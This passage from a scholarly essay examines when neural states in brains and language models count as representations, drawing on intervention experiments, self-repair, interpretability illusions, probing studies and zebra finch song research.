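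No finite set of tests can guarantee that an algorithm will keep fitting a model on new inputs. The forum discussion *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* points out that if an algorithm fits a model on the first n inputs, one can define another model that behaves identically on those inputs but doesn't fit the algorithm on input n + 1. Any science that generalises from examples has this problem, and the usual response is to look at how the system works.

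The half-circle of numbers shows why that helps. The comparing unit takes the first coordinate, cos(1.8n°), and the network treats the number with the lower coordinate as larger. For the numbers from 1 to 100, "it compares quantities" and "it compares first coordinates" give the same answers. Suppose the network is then given 101 and continues the curve at the same rate. The angle is 181.8°, and the first coordinate is about −0.9995, the same as for 99. The coordinate for 100 is −1, so the network will treat 101 as smaller than 100, whereas the coarser description predicts that it will treat 101 as larger. The coarser description is still good for the numbers the network learned, but predicting what it will do beyond them requires the finer one.

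## Testing for use by intervening on activations

Two networks can give the same answers about every number from 1 to 100 even when one compares quantities and the other looks up labels. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the activations and see what happens in the later layers. A careful test of use has four steps.

1. Name the consumer and the job that the state is supposed to do for it.
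2. Predict which later quantities should change if the state does that job, by how much, and which should stay the same.
3. Intervene on the state, preferably with a swap, which allows a more exact prediction than a removal.
4. Make comparable changes that should not have this effect, as controls.

Suppose a network with the half-circle of numbers is comparing 30 with 50, and we replace the pattern for 30 with the pattern for 70. If the comparing unit reads the pattern, its value should go from cos 54°, about 0.59, to cos 126°, about −0.59. If the hundred detectors read it, the detector for 30 should stop firing, the detector for 70 should start, and the other ninety-eight should stay silent. Both networks may give the same new answer, so we can tell them apart only by checking the later layer. The network does produce the pattern for 70, unlike the pattern halfway between 49 and 50.

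Each control should be about as large as the change being tested, unlike the patches along random directions in the running-maximum model.

### Causal relevance and causal role

If changing a state changes the output, the state is causally relevant. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that this doesn't establish what causal role the state plays, since the same effect may fit several accounts of what it does. They recommend stating the operation a component is supposed to perform and working out where and when the effects of changing it should appear.

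A male zebra finch learns a single courtship song. A brain area called HVC controls the song's timing, and a second area, Nif, sends excitatory input to HVC. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) silenced Nif in five birds with a drug. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were so degraded that they resembled the babbling of young birds. The same dose had no effect when injected just above Nif and closer to HVC, so leakage into HVC does not explain the degraded songs. This experiment alone might suggest that Nif supplies part of the song.

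But when the team destroyed Nif permanently, the birds resumed singing two days later, with much the same songs, even though they had not practised in between. Recordings suggest that the songs recovered because HVC adapted. Right after a lesion, HVC was much less active and its activity during song followed a different pattern, but both recovered over the next few days. The team models HVC as a chain of groups of neurons, each of which triggers the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons don't reach the threshold for firing, and activity often stops partway along the chain. Once the neurons have adjusted their thresholds, activity reaches the end again.

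Otchy and colleagues call an input permissive if a circuit needs it to function at that moment but gets no essential information from it, and instructive if it supplies such information. They found the same discrepancy in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex ruined the skill, but rats with permanent lesions there still had it when tested days later.

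In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) define a representation as neural activity whose function is to convey information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. By that definition, HVC's dependence on Nif is not enough to make Nif's activity a representation of the song.

The lesions alone don't settle the matter, because HVC may have been using information from Nif that it could also get elsewhere. Trusel, Zuo and colleagues (2025) tested this in two ways in *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*. They used light to stimulate the endings of Nif's neurons in HVC while birds sang. This raised HVC's activity but left the song unchanged, which is hard to explain if HVC was using the pattern of Nif's activity to determine the song. They also destroyed Nif together with two other sources of input to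 HVC and a further area of the song system, and the song again got worse only temporarily. Nif's role in adult song therefore seems likely to be permissive.

Other researchers had found that electrically stimulating a thalamic area cut songs off between syllables. Trusel and colleagues also tested this area, and found that stimulating only the neurons that run from it to HVC did not interrupt the song. Stimulating the surrounding tissue as well did interrupt it, but also made the birds blink and stop moving, even when they weren't singing. The earlier electrical stimulation had probably startled the birds by activating nearby visual pathways.

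### Used states that look unused

Suppose a network outputs max(a, b), the larger of two activations, and both are 3. If we set only one of them to 0, the output is still 3, but if we set both to 0, the output is 0. A researcher who removes one activation at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Replacing *a* with its value from another input can show that the network uses *a* even when removing *a* alone changes nothing. If the new value is 5, the output rises to 5, but if it is 1, the output doesn't change, so the result depends on which input we choose. Removing activations in combination also works, but ten components already have 1,023 possible combinations.

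Something similar happens in the control of eye movements. The primer *Methods matter* describes two brain areas, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, that connect directly to the circuits that move the eyes. Animals that permanently lose one area have only temporary trouble with rapid eye movements, while animals that lose both have lasting trouble.

Removals may not even distinguish a redundant state from a backup. Suppose a second network outputs a + c, where c = max(0, 3 − a). If a is 3, then c is 0 and the output is 3. If we remove a, c rises to 3 and the output stays the same. If we remove both, the output is 0. These outputs match the first network's, but c adds nothing to the output until a is removed. To tell the networks apart, we have to check whether the other activation changes when we remove a, because b stays at 3 while c rises.

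Language models behave somewhat like the second network. Their attention heads add their outputs to a running total, which the last step converts into a score, or logit, for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured each head's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct token. They then replaced that output with the head's output on unrelated text. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for the other 0.3, which Rushing and Nanda call self-repair.

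Rushing and Nanda found self-repair across several families and sizes of model, on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss of a head, so the model did better without that head. Some heads had a substantial direct effect that poorly predicted the result of replacing their output.

Part of the explanation is a normalisation step that divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to make the total smaller, which increases the weight of everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio of the old divisor to the new one is 1.02. The change in the logit is then

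(1.02 − 1) × 10 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31

The model loses 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no later head or unit has compensated. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers.

In other cases, later units had been offsetting part of the head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The other 0.7 counts as self-repair, even though the head's net contribution was only 0.3 before the removal. *Copy Suppression (2023)* studied self-repair in GPT-2 Small, a small language model, by removing three heads that copy the right name in the indirect object task. Two later heads that normally suppress such copying accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

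Rushing and Nanda are not very worried that repair will mislead researchers who only want to find the important heads, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out after partial repair. This is less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether a particular state is in use, because a small effect from intervening on it could mean that the state is unused, that something else does the same job, or that later units normally cancel most of its contribution.

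### Unused states that look used

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a network has two activations, u and v. On every normal input, u is either 1 or −1 and v is 0. The output equals v, so the network never uses u. We run the network on an input with u = −1 and swap in parts of the pattern from an input with u = 1.

| Part swapped | Resulting pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
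| u alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
| v alone | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Component along (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Component along (1, −1) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Whole pattern | (1, 0) | 0 |

Swapping along (1, 1) changes the sum u + v from −1 to 1 and leaves the difference u − v at −1, so the pattern becomes (0, 1). The reverse swap, which puts the component from an input with u = −1 into one with u = 1, gives (0, −1) and an output of −1. The output therefore follows the swapped-in value of u perfectly, and a researcher who looked only at this direction would think that the network uses it to carry u.

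In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion. The misleading direction combines a disconnected one, which varies with the input but can't affect the output, with a dormant one, which could affect the output but doesn't vary with the input. Distributed alignment search is prone to finding such combinations because it looks for directions that change the output in the desired way.

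Makelov and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model the indirect object task and searched the hidden units of an MLP layer for a direction that carried the order of the two names. An MLP layer processes each position in the text separately. This one has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected.

The team measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, with 100% meaning no preference remained. Swapping along the direction they found reduced it by 46.7%. When they left out the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction was only 13.5%. Swapping the whole layer's activations gave −8%, meaning the model preferred the right name slightly more than before. The team found an even more effective direction when they repeated the search with the layer's weights replaced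 by random ones.

They also ran the search on the running total to which all the layers add their outputs. Intervening on the direction it found reduced the preference by 140.7%, compared with 127.5% for the same direction without its approximately disconnected part and 123.6% for the whole state. These similar results suggest that the search can also find a direction the model uses.

### Whether the illusion is an illusion

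In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and treat such directions as facts about how networks work. They also argue that leaving out the disconnected part is a bad check, because it can reject a direction that everyone considers genuine. Their example, a small network from Makelov and colleagues' paper, takes a number x and produces the hidden pattern (x, 0, x). It then adds twice the second entry to the third, so its output is x. The third entry is supposed to carry the signal, while the first is disconnected and the second is dormant.

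If we run this network on 1 and swap in the third entry from a run on 5, the pattern becomes (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part of the direction (0, 0, 1), which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and calculate that a swap with this vector gives only 1.8. But they don't rescale the vector to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a swap requires. If we do, the output is 5. The supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0) also gives 5 when we treat it the same way. So the check fails in this network because it accepts both directions, not because it rejects the genuine one.

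Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between genuine and illusory directions is artificial in this network, since rotating the coordinates can swap their roles. Wu and colleagues make a similar point with the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two different ways. The same ambiguity arose in the two circuits for the matching task, where recoding turned an unused variable into a used one. Makelov and colleagues think this ambiguity doesn't extend to GPT-2, because a rotation there would have to mix activations from different parts of the model.

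Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The swap in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They also show that the measure can exaggerate small effects. It gives roughly 50% if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, although the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several parts of the model contribute to its choice of name, so a part that consistently has this much influence is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

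In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues used swaps to make a larger model, GPT-2 XL, give the wrong location for a landmark. Wu and colleagues object that each search for a direction used a single pair of facts, so it could find a direction that worked only for that pair.

These objections suggest that the illusion is less dangerous in practice, since a researcher who required a high rate of changed answers would have rejected the MLP direction. But they don't show that GPT-2 uses that direction. Swapping the whole layer's activations transfers everything in them that could indicate the order of the names, and this did not move the model towards the other name.

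### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why a part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole. They prove that if we divide a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping the parts add up approximately to the effect of swapping the whole. In the example with u and v, the two diagonal directions have effects of 1 and −1, which add up to 0. So a part has a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state changes the output in the opposite direction. The larger effect doesn't mean that the part isolates the concept better.

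Swapping a single direction in a network's internal state often changes the output more than swapping the whole state does. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on the final internal state of a language model reading movie reviews. Swapping a direction found by distributed alignment search moved the answer about three times as far as swapping the whole state. The usual training objective for the search rewards larger effects. When they changed only this objective, training the search to match the effect of swapping the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. With the usual objective, the search also found directions with strong effects at places in the network where swapping the whole state had no significant effect.

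The size of a learned effect therefore depends a lot on what the researcher trained the search to do. Swapping the whole state is a good control because it involves no training, but it can't catch every false success. For example, in the small network that copies x, swapping the whole state and swapping along (1, 1, 0) both give 5.

### Activations that no input produces

Most interventions create patterns that don't occur naturally. In the half-circle of numbers, 50 is at (0, 1) and 100 is at (−1, 0). If we put the first coordinate of 100 into the pattern for 50, we get (−1, 1), which lies well outside the half-circle. The comparing unit reads only the first coordinate, so it responds exactly as it does to 100. But if we give the same pattern to the hundred detectors, every detector from 50 to 100 fires.

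Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common methods, including distributed alignment search and sparse autoencoders, produce unnatural activations. They call this divergence from natural activations harmless if later processing ignores it and pernicious if it activates pathways that natural inputs leave inactive. Whether the divergence is harmful also depends on the claim a researcher wants to support. For example, the pattern (−1, 1) is acceptable for a claim about the comparing unit but not for one about the detectors.

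Rejecting patterns that are too far from natural ones may not solve the problem. In the network that copies x, this would favour the wrong direction. Swapping the third entry gives (1, 0, 5), which is about 2.83 from the nearest natural pattern, (3, 0, 3). Swapping along (1, 1, 0) gives (3, 2, 1), which is about 2.45 from the nearest one, (2, 0, 2). This second pattern is closer, but it gets its effect from an entry that is always 0 on real inputs. The first is unnatural mainly because of an entry that nothing reads.

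Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found the same problem in language models. They added hidden pathways to four models. These pathways were inactive on every prompt in the experiment, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to check which interventions depended on them. In a task about pronouns, two measures of distance from natural activations were worse than chance at identifying interventions that had succeeded through a hidden pathway. For the three kinds of pathway that pushed individual units outside their normal behaviour, 81–100% of the successes of distributed alignment search in this task came mainly from the hidden pathways.

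After an intervention, their own test forces each unit in later layers back into the range it has on natural inputs that lead to the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer remains. If the preference disappears, the intervention depended on unnatural activity. The test worked well when the hidden pathways drove individual units out of range, but it was unreliable when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

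In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one grammatical task, but only when Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the directions most likely to be genuine. So false successes of this kind seem rare in ordinary use and much more common when a researcher searches hard among the wrong directions. The true rates may be higher, since the test can miss unusual combinations.

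### Faults of the tests and faults of the criterion

The criterion is about what later processing does with a state, and nothing in the network with output v depends on u. The swap along (1, 1) copied information from u into v, so the researcher supplied a connection that the network lacks. The test is similarly at fault when an over-flexible alignment map performs a computation that the network doesn't. Someone who defines use as whatever an intervention reveals has to accept all these results, including that the network with output v uses u.

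The same is true of max(a, b). The network uses a, because on other inputs a is larger than b and determines the output. This answer requires treating use as a disposition. On the stricter reading, in which a state represents only when it makes a difference, neither a nor b would represent anything while both are 3, even though together they determine the output, which is a good reason to reject that reading. The zebra finch experiments likewise count against a criterion that requires only dependence, but not against one that requires the consumer to use the state as information.

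One difficulty for the dispositional reading is specifying which circumstances count. The backup activation c affects the output only when a is missing. If no natural input makes a fall below 3, c has no effect in normal operation, but it becomes essential if damage to the network removes a. We could count only circumstances that arise in normal operation, which would exclude c and the hidden pathways that Liu and Chen planted. This seems reasonable for explaining what a network ordinarily does, but an engineer who wants to know how it will cope with damage would need to consider a wider range of circumstances.

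If a and b are equal on every natural input, the network's behavior on those inputs can't show whether the output depends on a, b or both. An intervention that gives them different values shows how each is connected to the output, but only in a situation that never occurs naturally. We can therefore use the criterion to establish that the network uses the pair, but not to determine how much each one contributes.

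## Judging information that is encoded but not used

If a researcher decodes some information from a network, intervenes on it and finds no effect, the network may still use the information, because a second state may do the same job or later units may compensate. Even when the information is unused, that can mean four things. The table shows them with versions of the dots network that share a middle layer but differ in their outputs. In every version, a probe can perfectly recover the surplus, r − b, where r is the number of red dots and b is the number of blue dots.

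| Effect of the surplus | Output | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| None on any input | r + b | The later weights give the surplus no route to the output |
| None on the task studied | r + b, or r − b if a cue is on | Repeating the intervention with the cue on |
| Only in rare conditions | r + b + max(0, r − b − 20) | Trying pictures with a very large surplus |
| None until further learning | r + b now, r − b after retraining | Freezing the middle layer and training a new output |

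In the version with a threshold, 5 red dots and 3 blue ones give 8, as if the surplus didn't matter, but 30 red and 5 blue give 35 + 5 = 40. We can discover a cue or a threshold by keeping the weights fixed and varying the input. With an artificial network, we can also read the weights and sometimes prove that no input could make the information affect the output. Nobody can do either thoroughly with a brain, so a neuroscientist who concludes that some information has no effect at all is usually generalising from a few tasks.

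Further learning is harder to deal with, because a network that someone will later retrain is identical, before the retraining, to one that nobody will retrain, so no test at that stage can distinguish them. Both output r + b, and changing the blue unit's weight from 1 to −1 would make either output the surplus, r − b.

### The decoder's dictum

Brain-imaging researchers often infer representation from decoding alone. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this inference the "decoder's dictum", which holds that being able to decode information from a pattern of brain activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information.

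The rationale is plausible. If the brain represents something in a code, it must be able to decode it. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted activity and compares the sum with a threshold, does roughly what a single neuron could do with the same input. So if the classifier can distinguish faces from houses, it seems that a later brain area could too. Researchers already reject this inference for powerful non-linear classifiers, which might extract information that the brain could not.

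Ritchie and colleagues object that linear classifiers are also "greedy", since they exploit any difference between two conditions. For example, Seymour and colleagues decoded visual motion from brain scans with 86% accuracy in the primary visual cortex but only 65% in V5/MT+. Yet most neurons in V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion. The classifiers may have picked up a bias in how early visual areas respond to different directions, a bias that V5/MT+ lacks. Decoding can also miss information that is there. Single neurons in some areas of the macaque brain carry a lot of information about which face the animal is looking at, but Dubois and colleagues could not decode this from scans of the same areas.

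The timing of a signal also doesn't show whether the brain uses it to produce a movement. Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* (2020) that researchers might decode a movement from the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and body position, before the movement begins. The signal may just be a copy of the command, sent there by the motor cortex.

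The examples of motion and faces depend largely on the coarseness of brain scans. In an artificial network, researchers can read the exact numbers that the next layer receives, so the objection is weaker there. But a linear probe shows only that the next layer could extract the information with the right weights, not that it has them. For instance, the number probe in the running-maximum model found a direction far from the one that attention used.

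Ritchie and colleagues don't think that decoded information predicting what people do shows that the brain uses it, because it may only correlate with the information that the brain uses. They recommend starting from a psychological model of how people make a decision and checking whether brain activity predicts behaviour in the way the model implies.

### Visual categories and reaction times

*Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour* (Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson, 2018) uses a simple model to test for such information. A linear classifier draws a boundary through activation space, for example between animate and inanimate objects. The closer a pattern lies to the boundary, the more ambiguous it is. If the brain decides in a similar way, people should be quicker to categorise objects whose patterns lie farther from the boundary.

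The team used two existing sets of brain scans, each from 15 people who looked at pictures of objects while doing an unrelated task. One set covered 92 objects and the other 118. For each pair of categories, 50 other people sorted the same pictures online as fast as they could. The team then trained a classifier on the small cluster of voxels around each voxel. They checked whether it could classify new data, and whether the objects' distances from its boundary predicted the online reaction times.

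| Categories | Voxels with decodable information | Voxels linked to reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, 92 objects | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Animate or inanimate, 118 objects | 8,824 | 2,015 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 for faces, 0 for bodies |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 for either |
| Food or not food | 1,092 | 0 for food, 154 for not food |

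The team could decode whether an object was animate from activity throughout the ventral stream, the visual pathway most involved in recognising objects. The link with reaction times was strongest in the stream's later areas. In the second set of scans, the team could also decode this information from prefrontal cortex, but found no link with reaction times there.

This is evidence against the dictum, but it doesn't show that the remaining information is unused. People can tell humans from animals, so the brain must use information about the difference, even though no voxel passed the test for it. Grootswagers and colleagues warn that their model of the decision may be wrong, that the brain may combine activity over larger areas, and that the information may be used for another task. They also say that a link with reaction times doesn't prove that the brain uses the information. The results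 best fit the case where information has no effect on the task studied, but even there they show only that the team found no effect.

It is odd that distance from the classifier's boundary wasn't linked to response time for inanimate objects, because a brain that used the boundary should be slower near it on both sides. Perhaps people look for signs of an animal and answer "inanimate" when they find none. The comparison of faces with bodies tested this idea with two categories that each have their own signs. The link again appeared on only one side, but people may have treated that task as "face or not".

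Sorensen, Avcu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representation of phonological wordform in temporal cortex*, distinguish latent information from functional representation, which must also influence later processing. They note that reaction times can help test for this influence only in tasks where the response depends directly on the representation, and such tasks are hard to find. Their own method tests whether the activity that lets them decode a spoken word in one brain region helps predict how well they can decode the word in other regions a moment later. This could reveal a use that doesn't show up in the response. But it would miss information used only in a different task, and Baker and colleagues caution that inferring causes from time delays in the brain can be unreliable.

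### Grammar that language models don't need

Researchers who study language models had the same debate about probes. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a control version, they kept only the roughly 70,000 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the models for tense on sentences in both tenses. For a simple model that adds up word vectors, the probe was right 82.2% of the time after the control training and 82.4% after the same amount of ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing. The results were similar for more complex models, and when they probed for whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

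Much of this information came from the word vectors, which the team had taken from an earlier model. When they used random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell to about 61%, again with almost no difference between the two kinds of training. In another test, a model had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the team inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe could tell whether a string contained a c far better than chance, although the c was noise. Smaller models retained less of this information.

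These experiments show that training gave the models no reason to use the information, but they don't quite show that the models don't use it. Ravichander and colleagues did not intervene on the information about tense. A model trained only on the past tense might respond oddly to the present tense because its weights happen to be sensitive to the difference. If use depends on training history, that sensitivity has no function in the task. If use is a disposition, the information about tense might never affect the model's output, or might affect it only in conditions that didn't arise in training.

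In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did intervene on BERT's activations. They trained a linear probe to find a grammatical property in the activations, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

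Deleting information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT's last layer reduced its accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 61.9%, while the random deletion reduced it only to 89.7%. A probe could identify the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy and the ends with 83%, compared with about 59% for guessing. But deleting information about the starts slightly raised BERT's accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%, and deleting information about the ends raised it to 94.3%. Across the six properties tested, the probe's accuracy did not indicate how much a deletion would harm BERT's predictions.

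Deleting the phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer had no effect when the input included the words BERT had to predict. When the team hid those words, as BERT's training mostly does, deleting the ends of phrases reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, and the random deletion reduced it to 57.3%. Deleting boundaries from some of the middle layers also hurt performance. The information in the last layer may therefore have had a small effect on the second task, and some of it may be left over from earlier layers that had already used it. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so BERT may also have kept some of the information in another form.

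### Right answers that a model never gives

A probe can sometimes pick out a correct answer that a language model doesn't give. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They measured the model's knowledge of a fact by pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one:

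K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

The score can come from the model's outputs or from its activations. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58 bus. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. K is the fraction of these pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. When the score was the probability that the model would generate the answer, K was 0.375, or three pairs out of eight. When the researchers asked the model whether each answer was true and used its confidence as the score, K was 0.625. A linear probe on the model's activations ordered all eight pairs correctly, so K was 1.

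The probe gave a higher average K than any score based on outputs, for every model and every kind of question. The gap averaged 40% but ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma, so larger or newer models may not show a similar gap. For 7.2% of the questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the correct one a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on different questions, so it could not have memorised these facts.

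The probe reads the model's activations after the model has processed both the question and a proposed answer. In ordinary use, the model processes "Volvo Buses" as an answer only if it generates those words, so the information that they are correct can rarely affect its output. Asking the model to check a proposed answer closes part of the gap, which shows that some of the information that has no effect when the model answers questions does affect how it checks answers.

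The experiment can't show how to classify the rest. A different prompt might get the model to use it, or the model might need further training to do so. The researchers supplied a consumer themselves by using the probe to choose among the sampled answers. This raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

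### A phrase in a language not yet learned

The most serious objection to the use criterion concerns states that become useful only after further learning. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who has memorised a phrase in a foreign language by its sound. Suppose a traveller memorises "la cuenta, por favor" without knowing that it is Spanish for "the bill, please". The memory doesn't help the traveller understand spoken Spanish. Years later, after learning the language, the traveller recalls the phrase and understands it.

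The memory seems to have represented something all along, because it could have been wrong all along. If the traveller had memorised "la cuesta" ("the slope") instead, the memory would have been wrong from that day, and learning Spanish would only have revealed the mistake. But if representation begins with use, there would have been no mistake until the traveller learned Spanish. The example is better evidence that the memory represented the sounds than that it represented their meaning, since at first nothing in the traveller's head connected the phrase with bills.

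A similar case arises when engineers fine-tune a network, which means training it further for a new task. Suppose a second network also outputs the total, but its middle layer has only one unit, whose value is r + b. If we retrain only the output weights to report the surplus, the dots network can succeed with weights of 1 and −1. The second network cannot, because the patterns (3, 1) and (2, 2) both give its unit the value 4. The two networks behaved identically before retraining, so the information already in their middle layers must explain the difference. The best reason for the use criterion was that content explains success, and here unused information seems to explain success in learning.

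### Counting what a system could use

A defender of the criterion can answer that a state represents if the system is disposed to use it. This answer works well as long as the weights stay fixed. The network with the cue is disposed to use the surplus even while the cue is off, and the network with the threshold is disposed to use it even if no picture ever has enough red dots. But the traveller has to learn something first, and so does a network that has yet to be fine-tuned. Someone who could learn Spanish lacks the ability that a silent Spanish speaker has. If we also count whatever a system could use after learning, it is hard to set a limit. One brain area that responds to written words may have evolved to represent faces and objects, and by this standard it would have represented writing before anyone invented it.

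The retina raises the same problem, since its signals carry information about which object is in view. Glaser and colleagues note that a powerful decoder might be able to classify images from recordings of the retina, but this would not make classifying images the retina's main purpose. Baker and colleagues add that each of us already has such a decoder in the rest of our visual system. A person's retina might then represent objects for that person but not for an eavesdropper with less processing power, just as an encrypted file might represent its contents only for someone with the key.

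Even a criterion of actual use counts the retina as representing if the user is the whole visual system. The best reason to resist this conclusion is how we assign mistakes. When someone takes a wax apple for a real one, the signals from the retina are accurate about the light, and the mistake happens later.

With an unlimited decoder, even the dots network would represent almost anything that can be worked out from the numbers of dots. A decoder could add the entries of (3, 1) and (2, 5) and check that 4 is not prime and 7 is. It would also work on new pictures, so the network would represent whether the number of dots is prime, even though only the decoder works this out. *Pareto Probing* (2020) similarly warns that an overly complex probe may have learned the task itself, and argues for weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity. Allowing only weighted sums would exclude the prime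 numbers but not the surplus. Ravichander and colleagues could detect the random letter with every size of probe they tried, so even simple probes can recover noise.

It seems better to limit the learning than the decoder. Baker and colleagues mention states that will shape behaviour "under common circumstances of development". People commonly learn languages, and engineers commonly fine-tune language models. Brains also can't learn to use every pattern. Research on macaques suggests that the patterns an animal can use to control a brain-computer interface are largely those already well established in its brain. But limiting the learning to common circumstances makes representation depend on the future. If an engineer planned to retrain one of two identical networks, only that one would represent the unused information.

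Counting dispositions to be used also leaves open what kind of encoding an unused state has. Suppose no later layer reads the half-circle of numbers. Further training could add the hundred detectors, which would use the half-circle as a set of labels, or the comparing unit, which would use it as a quantity. The half-circle would therefore count as a representation, but nothing would make it a property encoding rather than a variable encoding.

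### Calling it information

The defender can instead keep the criterion strict and say that unused states carry information but represent nothing until something uses them. This is the natural view of the random letter, and it also seems right about the surplus. Noise that turns (3, 1) into (3.5, 0.5) changes the decoded surplus but not the output, so nothing has gone wrong. To predict whether retraining can succeed, we need to know only that the middle layer carries the surplus in a form the output weights can extract. This explains the difference between the two networks without mentioning content, which weakens the argument from fine-tuning.

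On this view, the dots network begins to represent the surplus when someone attaches a new output, even though its activation patterns stay the same. Anyone who thinks content depends on a consumer has already accepted this. The view is also hard to apply when we don't know whether information is being used. It would be premature to call the language models' unexpressed answers mere information, since the models already use some of that information when they check an answer.

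The traveller is a harder case. Someone who tries to memorise "la cuenta" but stores "la cuesta" has made a mistake. We can't describe it as a loss of information, because a memory that always swapped the two words would carry just as much information about which one the traveller had heard. The defender who refuses to call the stored phrase a representation gives up the most natural account of the mistake.

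### Storage and learning as consumers

A third option is to count memory as a consumer. Baker and colleagues allow that a state can be in use because it affects memory, even if it does not yet affect behaviour. The traveller's memory takes in the sounds of the phrase, and its function is to make the same sounds available later. If it stores "la cuesta", it has already failed on the first day, so this option correctly dates the mistake to that day.

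Strictly, though, memory consumes what the traveller heard and produces the stored phrase, which nothing has used yet. The stored phrase is wrong because of the function of the process that produced it, so this option relies on the producer, as Neander's theory does. It also explains little about content in general, because storage can work the same way whatever a pattern is about. A hard disk copies a recording of birdsong and a file of random numbers by the same process, so we could not work out what either file represents by treating the disk as a consumer.

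If learning counts as a consumer too, an artificial network in training uses nearly everything. A standard training rule changes each output weight by

Δwᵢ = η(t − y)aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, y is the network's output, t is the correct output and η is a small step size. Suppose we retrain the dots network to output the surplus, with η = 0.01. For the pattern (3, 1), the network outputs 4, but the correct output is 2. The red unit's weight changes by 0.01 × (−2) × 3 = −0.06, and the blue unit's by 0.01 × (−2) × 1 = −0.02. Whenever the output is wrong, every active unit affects the change in its own weight, even if it carries only noise.

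Counting storage and learning as consumers helps with the traveller's phrase, because the brain keeps forming memories, but not with the unused features of a finished network. The network's weights no longer change after training, so nothing consumes the surplus information until fine-tuning begins, yet the network was supposed to represent it already.

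## Deciding how much weight activation geometry deserves

Activation geometry covers the distances, directions and shapes that activation patterns form across many inputs. Suppose a model's activations for a hundred numbers form a smooth half-circle. If no later layer uses the half-circle, its shape is the only hint that the activations encode a quantity rather than a hundred separate labels. Even when a later layer does use it, researchers often notice the shape before they find that layer. It is unclear how much geometry can add to a claim about representation once researchers have tested for use.

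### What independent weight means

Suppose someone claims that a network encodes the day of the week as a cyclic quantity, not as seven labels. Call this claim R, the evidence about use U, and the finding that the seven patterns form a circle G. Geometry has independent weight if

P(R | U, G) ≠ P(R | U)

Learning about the circle should change how confident someone is in the claim, even if they already have all the evidence about use.

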